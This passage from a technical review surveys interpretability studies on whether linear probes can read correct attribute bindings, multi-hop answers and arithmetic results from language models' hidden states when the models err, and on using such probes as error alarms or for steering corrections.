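Information can also fade between the context and the point where the model needs it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models long sequences of unrelated words produced by a random walk on a hidden grid. The models' states came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, accuracy reached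 only about 40 percent, while some models exceeded 75 percent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The words' states reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a probe can decode it but it has no causal role in the response.

### One trial of the legible-failure test

*Legible Failures* looks for the binding after the model has read the question, using errors that the model makes without any misleading instruction. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each trial randomly pairs eight nouns from a pool of 47 with eight action words from a pool of 25.

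Suppose the prompt lists "lock: balance", "mutex: queue" and six other pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and then "The task for lock is:". The researchers compare the model's scores for the 25 action words at the final colon. If "queue" scores highest, the answer is wrong. They then give an earlier layer's hidden state at that colon to a probe that chooses among the same 25 words. If the probe chooses "balance", the correct binding was readable at that layer even though the model gave another answer.

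The researchers divided each model's 600 trials into three groups of 200. They trained a probe for every layer on the first group and used the second to choose the layer with the most accurate probe. They then retrained the chosen probe on both groups and tested it on the third. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

Keeping the third group separate matters because a model has dozens of layers to choose from. Suppose the third group contains 100 errors and no layer's probe has a true accuracy above 12.5 percent. Each measured score would typically be off by about 3 points by chance, and the highest score among 24 independent layers would be about 6 points too high.

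If a probe's input contained information only about which eight words were in the list, picking one at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Ravulapalli and colleagues use this as their baseline instead of the 4 percent for guessing among all 25 words. Also ruling out the model's wrong answer would raise the baseline to 14 percent when that answer came from the list, but this hardly changes the comparison.

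### How many errors were readable

Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probes identified the correct word in 32 percent of wrong answers on average, 19.6 percentage points above the baseline (95 percent interval 10.1 to 29.6). The median was 29 percent and the highest was 65 percent. The last column of the table comes from a control described below.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe accuracy on errors | Probe accuracy in control |
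|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 65% | 75% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 64% | 71% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 28% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| Pythia-410M | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | Not reported | 98% |

In the median model, the probe therefore failed to find the correct binding in 71 percent of errors. Some of its successes must also be luck. If the binding is readable in a share $s$ of errors and the probe otherwise picks a word from the list at random, its accuracy is

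$$p = s + \frac{1 - s}{8}$$

For $p = 0.29$, this gives $s \approx 0.19$, so about one error in five was readable beyond what guessing explains. Only four of the 14 models had a probe accuracy above 50 percent on errors. These averages don't identify which errors were readable.

The control keeps the list fixed and varies the question across the list's eight nouns, so a probe that didn't use the question would be right one time in eight. Accuracy exceeded the baseline in 15 of the 16 models, by 37 points on average.

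This comparison includes questions that the model answered correctly, so it shows that the probe follows the question in general, but not how well it does so on errors. In a second implementation, with four pairs and no filler, the researchers changed the noun in the question for four models. The probe then picked the new noun's word 73 to 87 percent of the time and the original noun's word 10 to 13 percent. On the eight models in this replication, the probes found the correct word in 47 to 80 percent of errors, against a baseline of 25 percent.

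### What an unreadable error means

A probe can fail to find the correct word even when the model has linked it to the noun. The patching experiments on lookbacks showed that the last token can hold a pointer such as "third pair" before the model retrieves the word. Because every trial has new pairs in a new order, a probe trained to name words can't get "balance" from "third pair". The states at the list could therefore still contain the correct binding when the state at the colon contains no sign of "balance".

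The probe may also be too weak. Even after retraining on 400 trials, it had only about 16 examples of each of the 25 words as the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right 52 percent of the time in the control, less often than the model itself was right in ordinary trials, so the hidden state in at least that model must contain information that the probe missed. The result also depends on the setup. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, which follows these errors through training, used a separate implementation with six pairs and found the correct binding in 95 percent of Pythia-1.4B's errors.

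The share of errors that were readable was lowest in some of the least accurate models. It was below the baseline in Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and barely above it in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Across the 14 models, this share tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.63), but Pythia-1.4B was a clear exception, with low accuracy and mostly readable errors.

Strong models can make too few errors to study. Qwen2.5-14B made about four in a test group of 200, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct about eleven, well below the minimum of 30 that Ravulapalli and colleagues had set in advance. They suggest that such models may have the most readable errors, because readability correlated with accuracy. But this extrapolates from models that make many errors, and the few errors that strong models make may have different causes. All 16 models also date from 2024 or earlier.

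### Overwritten and conditional bindings

The results so far concern facts that stay the same. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested lists in which a later instruction replaces a binding, and lists in which a binding applies only within a stated part of the text. On errors in Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy was 31 percent for replaced bindings and 28 percent for conditional ones. They describe both as near the baseline, presumably the 25 percent of their tests with four pairs. Stating in the prompt that a later instruction takes priority did not help, which suggests that the model didn't fail simply because it didn't know this rule.

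When facts change, a probe may find the old fact instead of the current one. In the follow-up, probes on a task with objects in boxes recovered an object's original location with 54 to 87 percent accuracy, but its current location with only 0 to 29 percent. Tang and colleagues likewise could not read the current contents of all the boxes from the last token in Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. These results fit the evidence that models leave the original bindings in place and apply changes only when a question requires it.

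### The last layers

In some models, the correct attribute becomes readable only near the last layer. Karim and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-3B on the task with KEY1 and KEY2. In wrong-candidate errors, their probes found the correct word 2 percent of the time before the first layer, 8 percent at layer 18 of 36, and 74 percent at the last layer. On the harder task, with three successive values for one key, the last-layer probe found it 35 percent of the time.

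The 74 percent figure is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because the question in this task always asks for KEY1. A probe could score well by finding the first value in the prompt, regardless of which key it belongs to. The experiment had no control that changed only the key in the question.

The best layer for a probe differs between model families. In *Legible Failures*, probes of Qwen2.5-3B did best on the validation trials at layers 32 and 33 of 36, which agrees with the late rise that Karim and colleagues found. Probes of Pythia-1.4B did best at layers 11 and 12 of 24. In the follow-up, a probe of Pythia-1.4B's last layer was right about 38 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent at the best layer. The later layers may have removed the binding, or changed it into a form that a linear probe reads less accurately.

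A late change in a model can completely replace a correct answer that was readable in earlier layers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, on a task of labelling short texts, using prompts whose examples had misleading labels. The correct answer was readable in nearly 100 percent of cases at layers 9 to 11, but in none by layer 14. With ordinary examples, it was still readable in 49 percent of cases at that layer. Patching confirmed that layer 14 had the largest effect of any single layer. The task does not involve binding, so the result only illustrates what could happen to a correct attribute after the model has found it.

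It is tempting to conclude from a readable binding that the model discarded the information when it produced its answer. A small example adapted from the follow-up shows why this does not follow. Suppose the answer is always Paris or Bangkok, and the model gives these scores:

| Correct answer | Score for Paris | Score for Bangkok |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | −2 |
| Bangkok | 0 | −1 |

The model always answers "Paris", so it is wrong whenever the answer is Bangkok. But you can always tell the correct answer from its scores, because Bangkok's score is higher when Bangkok is right than when Paris is, though still below Paris's score. A probe that reads Bangkok from the hidden state therefore adds no information beyond what is already in the scores.

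The follow-up therefore trained one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state and another on its scores for the 25 action words, and tested both on prompts with new wording. On 193 errors, the hidden-state decoder was right 14 percent of the time and the score decoder 18 percent, while guessing among the six action words in a prompt would give 17 percent. The hidden state had no advantage, but neither decoder had learned much that carried over to the new wording, so the comparison is a weak test of whether the scores lose information that the hidden state holds. In a related task, six models had to follow a variable through Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at roughly six to nine times the rate of guessing, but it did not do better than the model's own scores in any of the six.

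## Can the hidden state warn of a wrong binding, or correct it?

An alarm for binding errors would compare the binding that a probe reads from the hidden state with the answer the model is about to give. If the probe reads "Bangkok" for Bob while the model is about to answer "Paris", the system could hold the answer back. This can only work if the correct binding is often readable from the hidden state when the model answers wrongly, as Ravulapalli and colleagues found in some models but not in others. The probe's reading must also differ from the model's answer more often when that answer is wrong than when it is right. The alarm also has to catch errors that the model's answer probabilities don't already reveal, because those probabilities are much easier to obtain.

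### Scoring disagreement

Ravulapalli and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number, the signed disagreement score:

$$c = \begin{cases} +q & \text{if the probe's reading matches the model's answer} \\ -q & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the probe's confidence in its reading, and a low $q$ is a warning. In each of the following invented cases, the prompt lists several people, the question is where Bob lives, and the correct answer is Bangkok.

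| Model's answer | Probe's reading | Probe's confidence | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok (right) | Bangkok | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Bangkok (right) | Bangkok | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Paris (wrong) | Bangkok | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Paris (wrong) | Bangkok | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Paris (wrong) | Paris | 0.6 | +0.6 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The signed score ranks the right answer higher in five of them, for an AUROC of 0.83. It misses the sixth because the probe makes the same mistake as the model in the last row, and comparing the two cannot detect a mistake they share.

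Without the sign, the probe's confidence ranks the right answer higher in only three pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The probe can be confident in the correct binding while the model gets it wrong, so high confidence is weak evidence that the model's answer is right. On the real data, raw probe confidence likewise improved on the model's own confidence by only 0.003 in AUROC, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.024.

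The alarm also goes off when the probe misreads the binding, unless the misreading happens to match the model's answer. In a model whose bindings the probe mostly can't read, the alarm would go off for right and wrong answers alike.

### Comparison with the model's own uncertainty

Ravulapalli and colleagues compared the score with three measures that need only the model's output. They tested 16 models and used all 200 test trials per run, including both correct and incorrect answers.

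| Output measure | What it uses | Mean AUROC gain of the signed score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Gap between the two highest answer scores | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Repeated sampling | Share of 16 sampled answers that give the most common word | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability over the 25 possible words | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

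A gain of 0.079 means that the score correctly ranks about eight more of every hundred pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Entropy is the strongest of the three baselines, and the interval for the comparison with it includes zero. On average, then, the probe may add nothing to entropy, which is easy to calculate from the answer probabilities.

The models vary widely around this average. In the four models whose probes found the correct word in more than half of errors, the score beat entropy by 0.11 to 0.21. In the five models whose probes found it least often, entropy beat the score by 0.06 to 0.13. Such an alarm could therefore be useful for some models, but someone would first have to measure how often a probe finds the correct word in each model's errors.

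The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 400 labelled trials, while the three output measures had no training. A fairer comparison would use a detector trained on the model's answer scores with the same labels, but Ravulapalli and colleagues did not include one.

### New words, new prose and more interference

To test whether probes need retraining for each kind of text, Ravulapalli and colleagues also trained them once and then changed the test conditions. Across six models, the signed score beat the model's confidence by an average of 0.12 under the original conditions. The average advantage was 0.11 with new nouns and action words, 0.10 with new filler prose and 0.09 with a new level of interference. It was positive in all six models under each change.

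Combining two changes reduced the average to about 0.07. One model, OLMoE-1B-7B, then did 0.08 to 0.15 worse than its own confidence. It had also gained the least under the original conditions.

These results are encouraging, but the paper compares them only with confidence, not with entropy, which is harder to beat. The result for new words is also hard to interpret, because a probe trained to choose among 25 fixed words can't output any other word, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled such cases.

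### Does the hidden state contain more than the answer scores?

A more basic objection comes from the same researchers. As the earlier example of a model that always answers "Paris" showed, a probe can beat the model's answer without having access to anything the model's scores lack. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* puts this in terms of information. Let $Z$ be the correct binding, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ the scores for the possible answers and $A$ the answer itself. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and $A$ from $S$, so

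$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid A)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the correct binding. Only the first inequality concerns information that is in the hidden state but missing from the scores. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures both steps together.

In the "Paris" example, if Paris and Bangkok are correct equally often, knowing only the model's answer leaves one bit of uncertainty about which is correct, while knowing either the hidden state or the scores leaves none.

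Karim and colleagues' efficiency measure, which divides the information in the answer by the information in the hidden state, has the same problem. It equals zero in this example, which seems to show a severe failure to use the hidden state, even though someone who could see the scores would always know the right answer.

The earlier comparison on Pythia-1.4B between a decoder for the hidden state and a decoder for the scores tests this objection. It measured log loss, which also takes the decoders' confidence into account. On the fully trained model's errors, the difference was 0.007 in favour of the score decoder, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. After only 1,000 training steps, the score decoder was far better on the model's errors, by 1.811.

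Both decoders did poorly with only 20 training examples per word, so their tie at the end of training is weak evidence that the scores contain everything. The test also used the last hidden state, whereas the alarm uses whichever layer works best. In Pythia-1.4B that is a middle layer, where a linear probe finds the binding much more easily. The objection therefore removes one argument for looking inside the model, but using a middle layer might still be more practical.

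In another set of Pythia-1.4B trials, the fully trained model made 272 errors on prompts with six pairs, and a probe found the correct word in 225 of them. In 78 of those 225, the model gave the correct word a probability of at least one sixth, the value for an even spread over the six words, so the plain probabilities already gave some evidence of the right answer. In the other 147, the probability was lower. A hidden-state probe adds the most in these 147 cases, though a decoder trained on the full pattern of scores might recover some of them too.

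### Steering toward the decoded binding

If a probe can read the right word, a system could try to make the model say it. Ravulapalli and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state during the run. They first averaged the hidden states for each possible answer over the training trials. Suppose the probe reads "balance" but the model is about to say "queue". They then change the state $h$ to

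$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mu_{\text{balance}} - \mu_{\text{queue}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{balance}} - \mu_{\text{queue}} \rVert}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average state for that answer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the push is half as long as the hidden state itself. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. The method needs labels to train the probe but not to correct a new answer.

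The prompts had six pairs followed by 256 tokens of filler that resembled code. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 28.0). These five models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers kept | Errors repaired by random push | Errors repaired with correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
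| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

The last two columns are controls. A random push of the same length repaired few errors, so the direction matters. Pushing toward the correct word, taken from the labels, shows the most that steering at this layer could achieve. In Qwen2.5-1.5B that limit is 94 percent of errors repaired, so the probe's misreadings are the main obstacle. In DeepSeek-Coder it is only 18 percent, so a better probe would hardly help.

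Steering also breaks answers that were right, when the probe misreads a binding that the model had used correctly. If $p$ is the original accuracy, $r$ the share of errors repaired and $k$ the share of right answers kept, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - p)\,r - p\,(1 - k)$$

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, repairs add 21 points and damage removes 11.5, which leaves a gain of 9.5. For Qwen2.5-14B, repairs add nearly 6 points and damage removes more than 5. A more accurate model has more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair, so at 89 percent accuracy, the repair rate has to be over eight times the damage rate to keep accuracy from falling.

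The layer also has to be chosen for each model. In a separate implementation that fixed the layer in advance, steering toward the probe's prediction repaired 25 to 59 percent of errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19 percent in four small models from other families. Even steering toward the correct label repaired at most 38 percent of errors in the non-Pythia models.

Steering can correct an answer only if the system already has a good guess at the right word. When the answer is one word, the system could output that guess directly. Steering is more useful as a causal test, which is how Ravulapalli and colleagues present it. It shows that moving the state in this direction changes the answer, but not that the model normally relies on that direction.

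The follow-up applied the method to Pythia-1.4B at different points in training. After 8,000 steps, pushing toward the correct word repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing toward the probe's reading repaired 56 and slightly lowered overall accuracy. By the end of training, pushing toward the correct word repaired 241 of 271 errors, and pushing toward the probe's reading repaired 174. The layer could control the answer long before steering by the probe became useful. More accurate probe readings would naturally explain the improvement, but the saved results don't record which readings were correct.

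### Putting the binding back into the prompt

A less invasive repair changes the prompt instead of the hidden states. The system reads the binding with a probe, writes it into the prompt just before the question, and runs the model again. Ravulapalli and colleagues restated whatever binding the probe found, whereas Karim and colleagues had earlier restated the true binding, which requires knowing the right answer in advance.

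Across six models, this raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points (interval 7.6 to 33.0). Accuracy fell only for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already 94 percent accurate and lost 5 points. Restating a wrong binding in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by an average of 9.6 points, so the gain comes from the content of the extra line, not its presence.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained the most, with accuracy rising from 28 to 69 percent. The 69 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the probe results for the same model. When the restated binding was wrong, accuracy was about 25 percent. For accuracy to average 69 percent, the probe would have had to be right in at least 58 percent of trials, even if the model always followed a correct restatement. In the main test of readable errors, the probe was right in at most 37 percent. The prompt experiment used separate runs and may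 have had a better probe, but the researchers did not keep records of individual trials, so this can't be checked.

### Attempts at correction that failed

Two other groups found that errors were much harder to correct than to detect with a probe. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to seven billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They trained probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then pushed the hidden state along the direction that separated the two. None of the six strengths they tried corrected a wrong answer in any model.

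In every model with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better detector of errors than the probes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.75 for this probability and 0.67 for the best probe. The probes' one advantage was that they could give a warning before the model produced its first token.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used a higher-stakes task in which models read 400 short patient descriptions and messages, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe of Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's written answers flagged only 45 percent of the hazards. The researchers then tried to correct the missed ones. Steerling-8B, the other model in the table, routes its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts,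 which an experimenter can turn up or down.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

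The last two rows show results at the best strength tried. Both methods push the hidden state from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones. At a tenth of its best strength, the layer-23 version corrected five missed hazards but lost five that had been detected. At its best strength it produced a net gain, but left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. The counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether steering caused false alarms about harmless ones.

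The gap between the probe's results and the model's answers may be smaller than it looks. The researchers searched the answers for key phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's measured detection rate to 73 percent. The probe's task may also have been easy. Doctors wrote half the cases for the study, and 66 percent of those were hazardous, compared with 6 percent of the real messages. A probe that recognised only the source of a case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83, and this one scored 0.96 at the first layer. So the probe may have relied on features of the wording that the model never used as signs of danger.

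### Why binding errors were easier to correct

The most important difference is probably the target. Ravulapalli and colleagues choose a new direction for each question, toward the particular word the probe has read. Roy and colleagues use one direction for every question, from "wrong" toward "right", which doesn't specify an answer. A simplified model shows why this matters. If the score of answer $a$ is $u_a^\top h$, adding a fixed vector $v$ changes it by

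$$u_a^\top (h + v) - u_a^\top h = u_a^\top v$$

which is the same for every question. A push that turns "Paris" into "Bangkok" where Bangkok is right also favours Bangkok where Paris is right. Later layers could in principle respond differently to each question, but nothing in the trivia results suggests that they did.

In the medical task, the right correction was always to warn of a hazard, so one fixed direction could help, and it did a little. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports another failure, from applying the same correction to all 1,273 medical test questions. Building that correction from up to five directions instead of one did not solve the problem.

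The binding task also differs from trivia in that the prompt contains the right word. A model may get a trivia question wrong because it never learned the fact, and then no direction could retrieve it.

The best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in three models, adjusting the strength so that each disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of the difference between the average states. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a probe in Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real entities, such as places, from questions about invented ones, but pushing along the difference between the two groups' average states made the model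 fabricate more.

It may be possible to choose probe directions that work for both detection and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. This made the probes much better for steering, while their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

The specific target seems to matter more than the type of direction. Ravulapalli and colleagues succeeded by steering along differences between average states, but the follow-up used the probe's own weights and still repaired 64 percent of errors in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. This remains a guess, because nobody has run the binding method on the trivia or medical questions.

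### What a working monitor would need

Even without a way to correct errors, an alarm could send doubtful answers to a person or a second system, as Basu and colleagues suggest. It would need access to the hidden states, which usually means running it on an open model or on the developer's own servers.

Karim and colleagues describe an alternative that needs only token probabilities. The model writes out its reasoning as a list of claims, each citing part of the prompt. A second model estimates how well the prompt supports each claim, once with the cited text and once with that text blanked out. If blanking it out makes too little difference, the method flags the answer. With long filler, Mistral-7B was right in 99.5 percent of the cases that passed and 64 percent of those flagged. On ordinary reading-comprehension questions the gap was smaller, about 82 versus 60 percent, and at most a quarter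 of the answers passed. The method can't check an answer given without written reasoning.

A hidden-state probe needs labelled examples as well. The experiments required no manual labelling, because the researchers generated the pairs themselves and knew all 25 possible answers. For a contract or a medical record, someone would have to mark which attribute belongs to which person, and the possible answers would not fit on a short list. The probe also has to be retrained on labelled examples when the model changes. When one model was trained further on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86 to 71 percent. With the probe retrained at each stage, accuracy fell only to 79 percent.

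It is even less clear whether binding probes work on natural text. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025) found that general detectors of false statements all performed close to random on text unlike their training data. They also traced much of the leading method's success on one dataset to a spurious correlation. Binding probes have a narrower task and still worked when the filler prose was new, but that prose surrounded the same kind of artificial list.

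The disagreement score compares two single words, so it is harder to apply to longer answers. If the model writes "He moved to the Thai capital in May", the monitor has to determine at which token to read the hidden state and whether the sentence agrees with "Bangkok".

Rare errors make all of this harder. Suppose a model gets 2 percent of bindings wrong, and an alarm catches 80 percent of those errors but also flags 10 percent of right answers. In 1,000 answers, it would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Ravulapalli and colleagues had too few errors from their most accurate models to say much about how well an alarm works on those models.

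They developed the method with coding agents in mind. In 27 percent of the failed software repairs they examined, the model opened a file that needed changing but never edited it. The model may have had information that it did not use, but they have not connected these failures to binding errors. They propose testing the alarm on an agent that reads the name of a variable or function and then edits the wrong one.

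## Do failed compositions and reversals leave a readable trace?

A detector for binding errors can check the hidden state for the correct word because that word is in the prompt. The answer to a two-hop or reverse question has to come from the weights, and when the model fails, that answer may never have reached the hidden state. A probe might then find only signs that something is missing.

### What there is to find

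What a probe could find depends on how the model failed. The first three rows of the table are about the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and the last is about a question on Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

| What went wrong | Is the right answer in the hidden state? | What else a probe might find |
|---|---|---|
| The model never formed the bridge entity, John Lennon | No, unless a shortcut from the song supplies it | No performer where there should be one |
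| It formed Lennon but didn't use him for the second lookup | No, with the same exception | Lennon |
| It recalled Yoko Ono, but another name outweighed hers | Yes | The competing name |
| It never stored the fact in reverse | No | Little specific recall about Mary |

A bridge entity that can be read from the hidden state is useful even when the answer can't be. A system that finds "John Lennon" there could add the name to the prompt and ask for his spouse, so the model would only have to answer a one-hop question. This might often help, since Pan and colleagues cite work in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop.

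Failure to detect a bridge entity is a poor sign of a composition error, at least with current tools. Patchscopes often misses the entity even when the model answers correctly, so a detector that relied on its absence would flag many correct answers. Finding the entity doesn't show that composition succeeded either, because a bridge entity that forms too late for the second hop is still readable in the upper layers.

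After training only in the direction from Tom to Mary, the one-layer transformer of Ma and colleagues has no reverse link that a probe could detect. Given Mary, it scores Tom exactly the same as every other candidate name. The input still identifies Mary, but nothing the model computes from it indicates Tom.

A probe trained on questions about Mary Lee Pfeiffer could appear to find Tom even if the hidden state doesn't encode him. Her son is the same in every question, whereas the pairs in the binding experiments change with every prompt, so the probe could memorise that her hidden state goes with the label "Tom". Testing on people who were not in the training data prevents this, but a probe that chooses from a fixed list of names can't output a name outside that list. Two-hop questions avoid this limitation when many subjects share a small set of answers, such as countries or chemical elements,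 because the probe can be tested on new subjects whose answers were in its training data.

### Right and wrong answers when every fact is known

Liu and colleagues, who reported layer-order inversion, also compared multi-hop questions the model got right with those it got wrong. They used only questions for which the model answered every single-hop part correctly, so missing facts can't explain the failures. Their counts give the following failure rates.

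| Hops | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 298 of 531 (56%) | 420 of 1,029 (41%) |
| 3 | 366 of 499 (73%) | 477 of 807 (59%) |
| 4 | 178 of 220 (81%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

Liu and colleagues found that Patchscopes descriptions of early layers mentioned the later entities in the chain less often in failed questions than in successful ones, especially at the last token. In the four-hop question about *Imagine*, these later entities are Japan and Tokyo. They also compared the model's states with those it forms for the matching single-hop questions. The similarity was greater for successful questions than for failed ones, and the gap widened for later hops.

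The second difference appeared in the deep layers, where the final answer should stand out at the last token. In failed questions, the answer often remained rare in the descriptions or was only about as common as the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls too little about the later hops, or that late attention doesn't amplify the answer enough.

When the model also lacked one of the single facts, the first entities in the chain were much harder to read at the subject. In principle, this difference could help separate missing knowledge from failed composition.

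All of these are averages, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether they could identify individual failures. A difference in averages can be real and still make a weak alarm. Suppose the answer is readable in early layers for a share $p$ of right answers and a share $q$ of wrong ones. An alarm that uses only this yes-or-no signal has

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

If the alarm flagged 60 percent of the errors and 40 percent of the correct answers, its AUROC would be only 0.60.

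A more basic obstacle is that a monitor wouldn't have the correct answer, whereas Liu and colleagues could count mentions of "Tokyo" because they knew it was correct. A monitor could instead check whether any one entity dominates the deep layers, but a confident wrong answer would pass, and the model's output probabilities may already reveal an uncertain one. The failed questions may also differ in subject from the successful ones. If their answers are more often obscure people, those answers would appear less often in Patchscopes output for that reason alone.

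The method also requires a lot of computation. Examining all 32 layers at one position takes about 3,000 generated texts, at 96 per source layer. A trained probe would require far less computation.

### Probes that foresee arithmetic errors

The closest direct test of whether a probe can predict that a computation will fail comes from arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. They used 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and held out 30 percent for testing. The probes predicted only the first digit of the result, where most of the model's errors occurred.

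One of their probes treats the ten digits as points on a circle. It projects the hidden state $h$ onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\; w_2^\top h), \qquad \text{digit} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

In the last layers, this probe predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92 percent accuracy. A second probe of the same kind, trained to predict the correct digit, was about as accurate, even though half the model's answers were wrong. When the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. The disagreement score for bindings uses the same idea. Most versions of the detector distinguished right answers from wrong ones with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

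The probe might have learned to add the numbers itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, which recovered the individual digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. If the probe did the addition, it should have been able to recover the sum from that layer too, but the sum became readable only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues cautiously interpret this to mean that the late layers contain a partial, noisy result that the probe refines.

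The detectors also worked without further training on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation, with an accuracy of about 85 percent. In a set of 685 steps, the best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 12 percent of the wrong ones, and most wordings of the request left all 22 correct steps intact.

A failed composition might leave a similar partial result if the second lookup began but was too weak. The question about Mozart's mother's spouse, where the bridge entity outweighed the right name, may be such a case. If the bridge entity never formed, there may be no partial result to refine. Addition is also easier to probe because both numbers are in the prompt and there are only ten possible digits, all of which occur in the probe's training data.

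### Warnings from the question alone

Some methods try to predict an error from how the model processes the question. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, use only the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the prompt. Their basic measure is surprisal, which is high when a word is unexpected:

$$s(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

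They combined it with related measures to predict when seven models would misread idioms, metaphors and metonymy (for example, "Washington" for the US government). They scored the predictions by F1, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of warnings that are correct.

The highest scores are misleading because flagging every sentence gives a high F1 when the model is usually wrong. If the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, that F1 is $2e/(1+e)$. For Llama 3.2 1B on one dataset, the new measures and all three simpler baselines scored 98.9 percent, the same as flagging every sentence would score if the model were wrong about 98 percent of the time. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, a small neural network using measures focused on the difficult phrase scored between 12 and 40 percent on four of the five datasets, where the baselines scored zero.

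Surprisal is of little use for detecting composition errors. An idiom can contain words that are unexpected in context, but "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" is ordinary English. Surprisal might be high when the model doesn't know a song, but a composition error by definition involves facts the model can recall.

Hidden states at the end of the question contain more information about whether the answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict correctness before the model produced the first word of its answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also worked on other sets of factual questions and predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did. They did worse on mathematical reasoning, which is compatible with the results of Sun and colleagues,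 who trained their detectors on arithmetic. Probes trained on single facts may also do worse on composition, because they could respond to how familiar *Imagine* and Lennon are and miss the model's failure to combine them.

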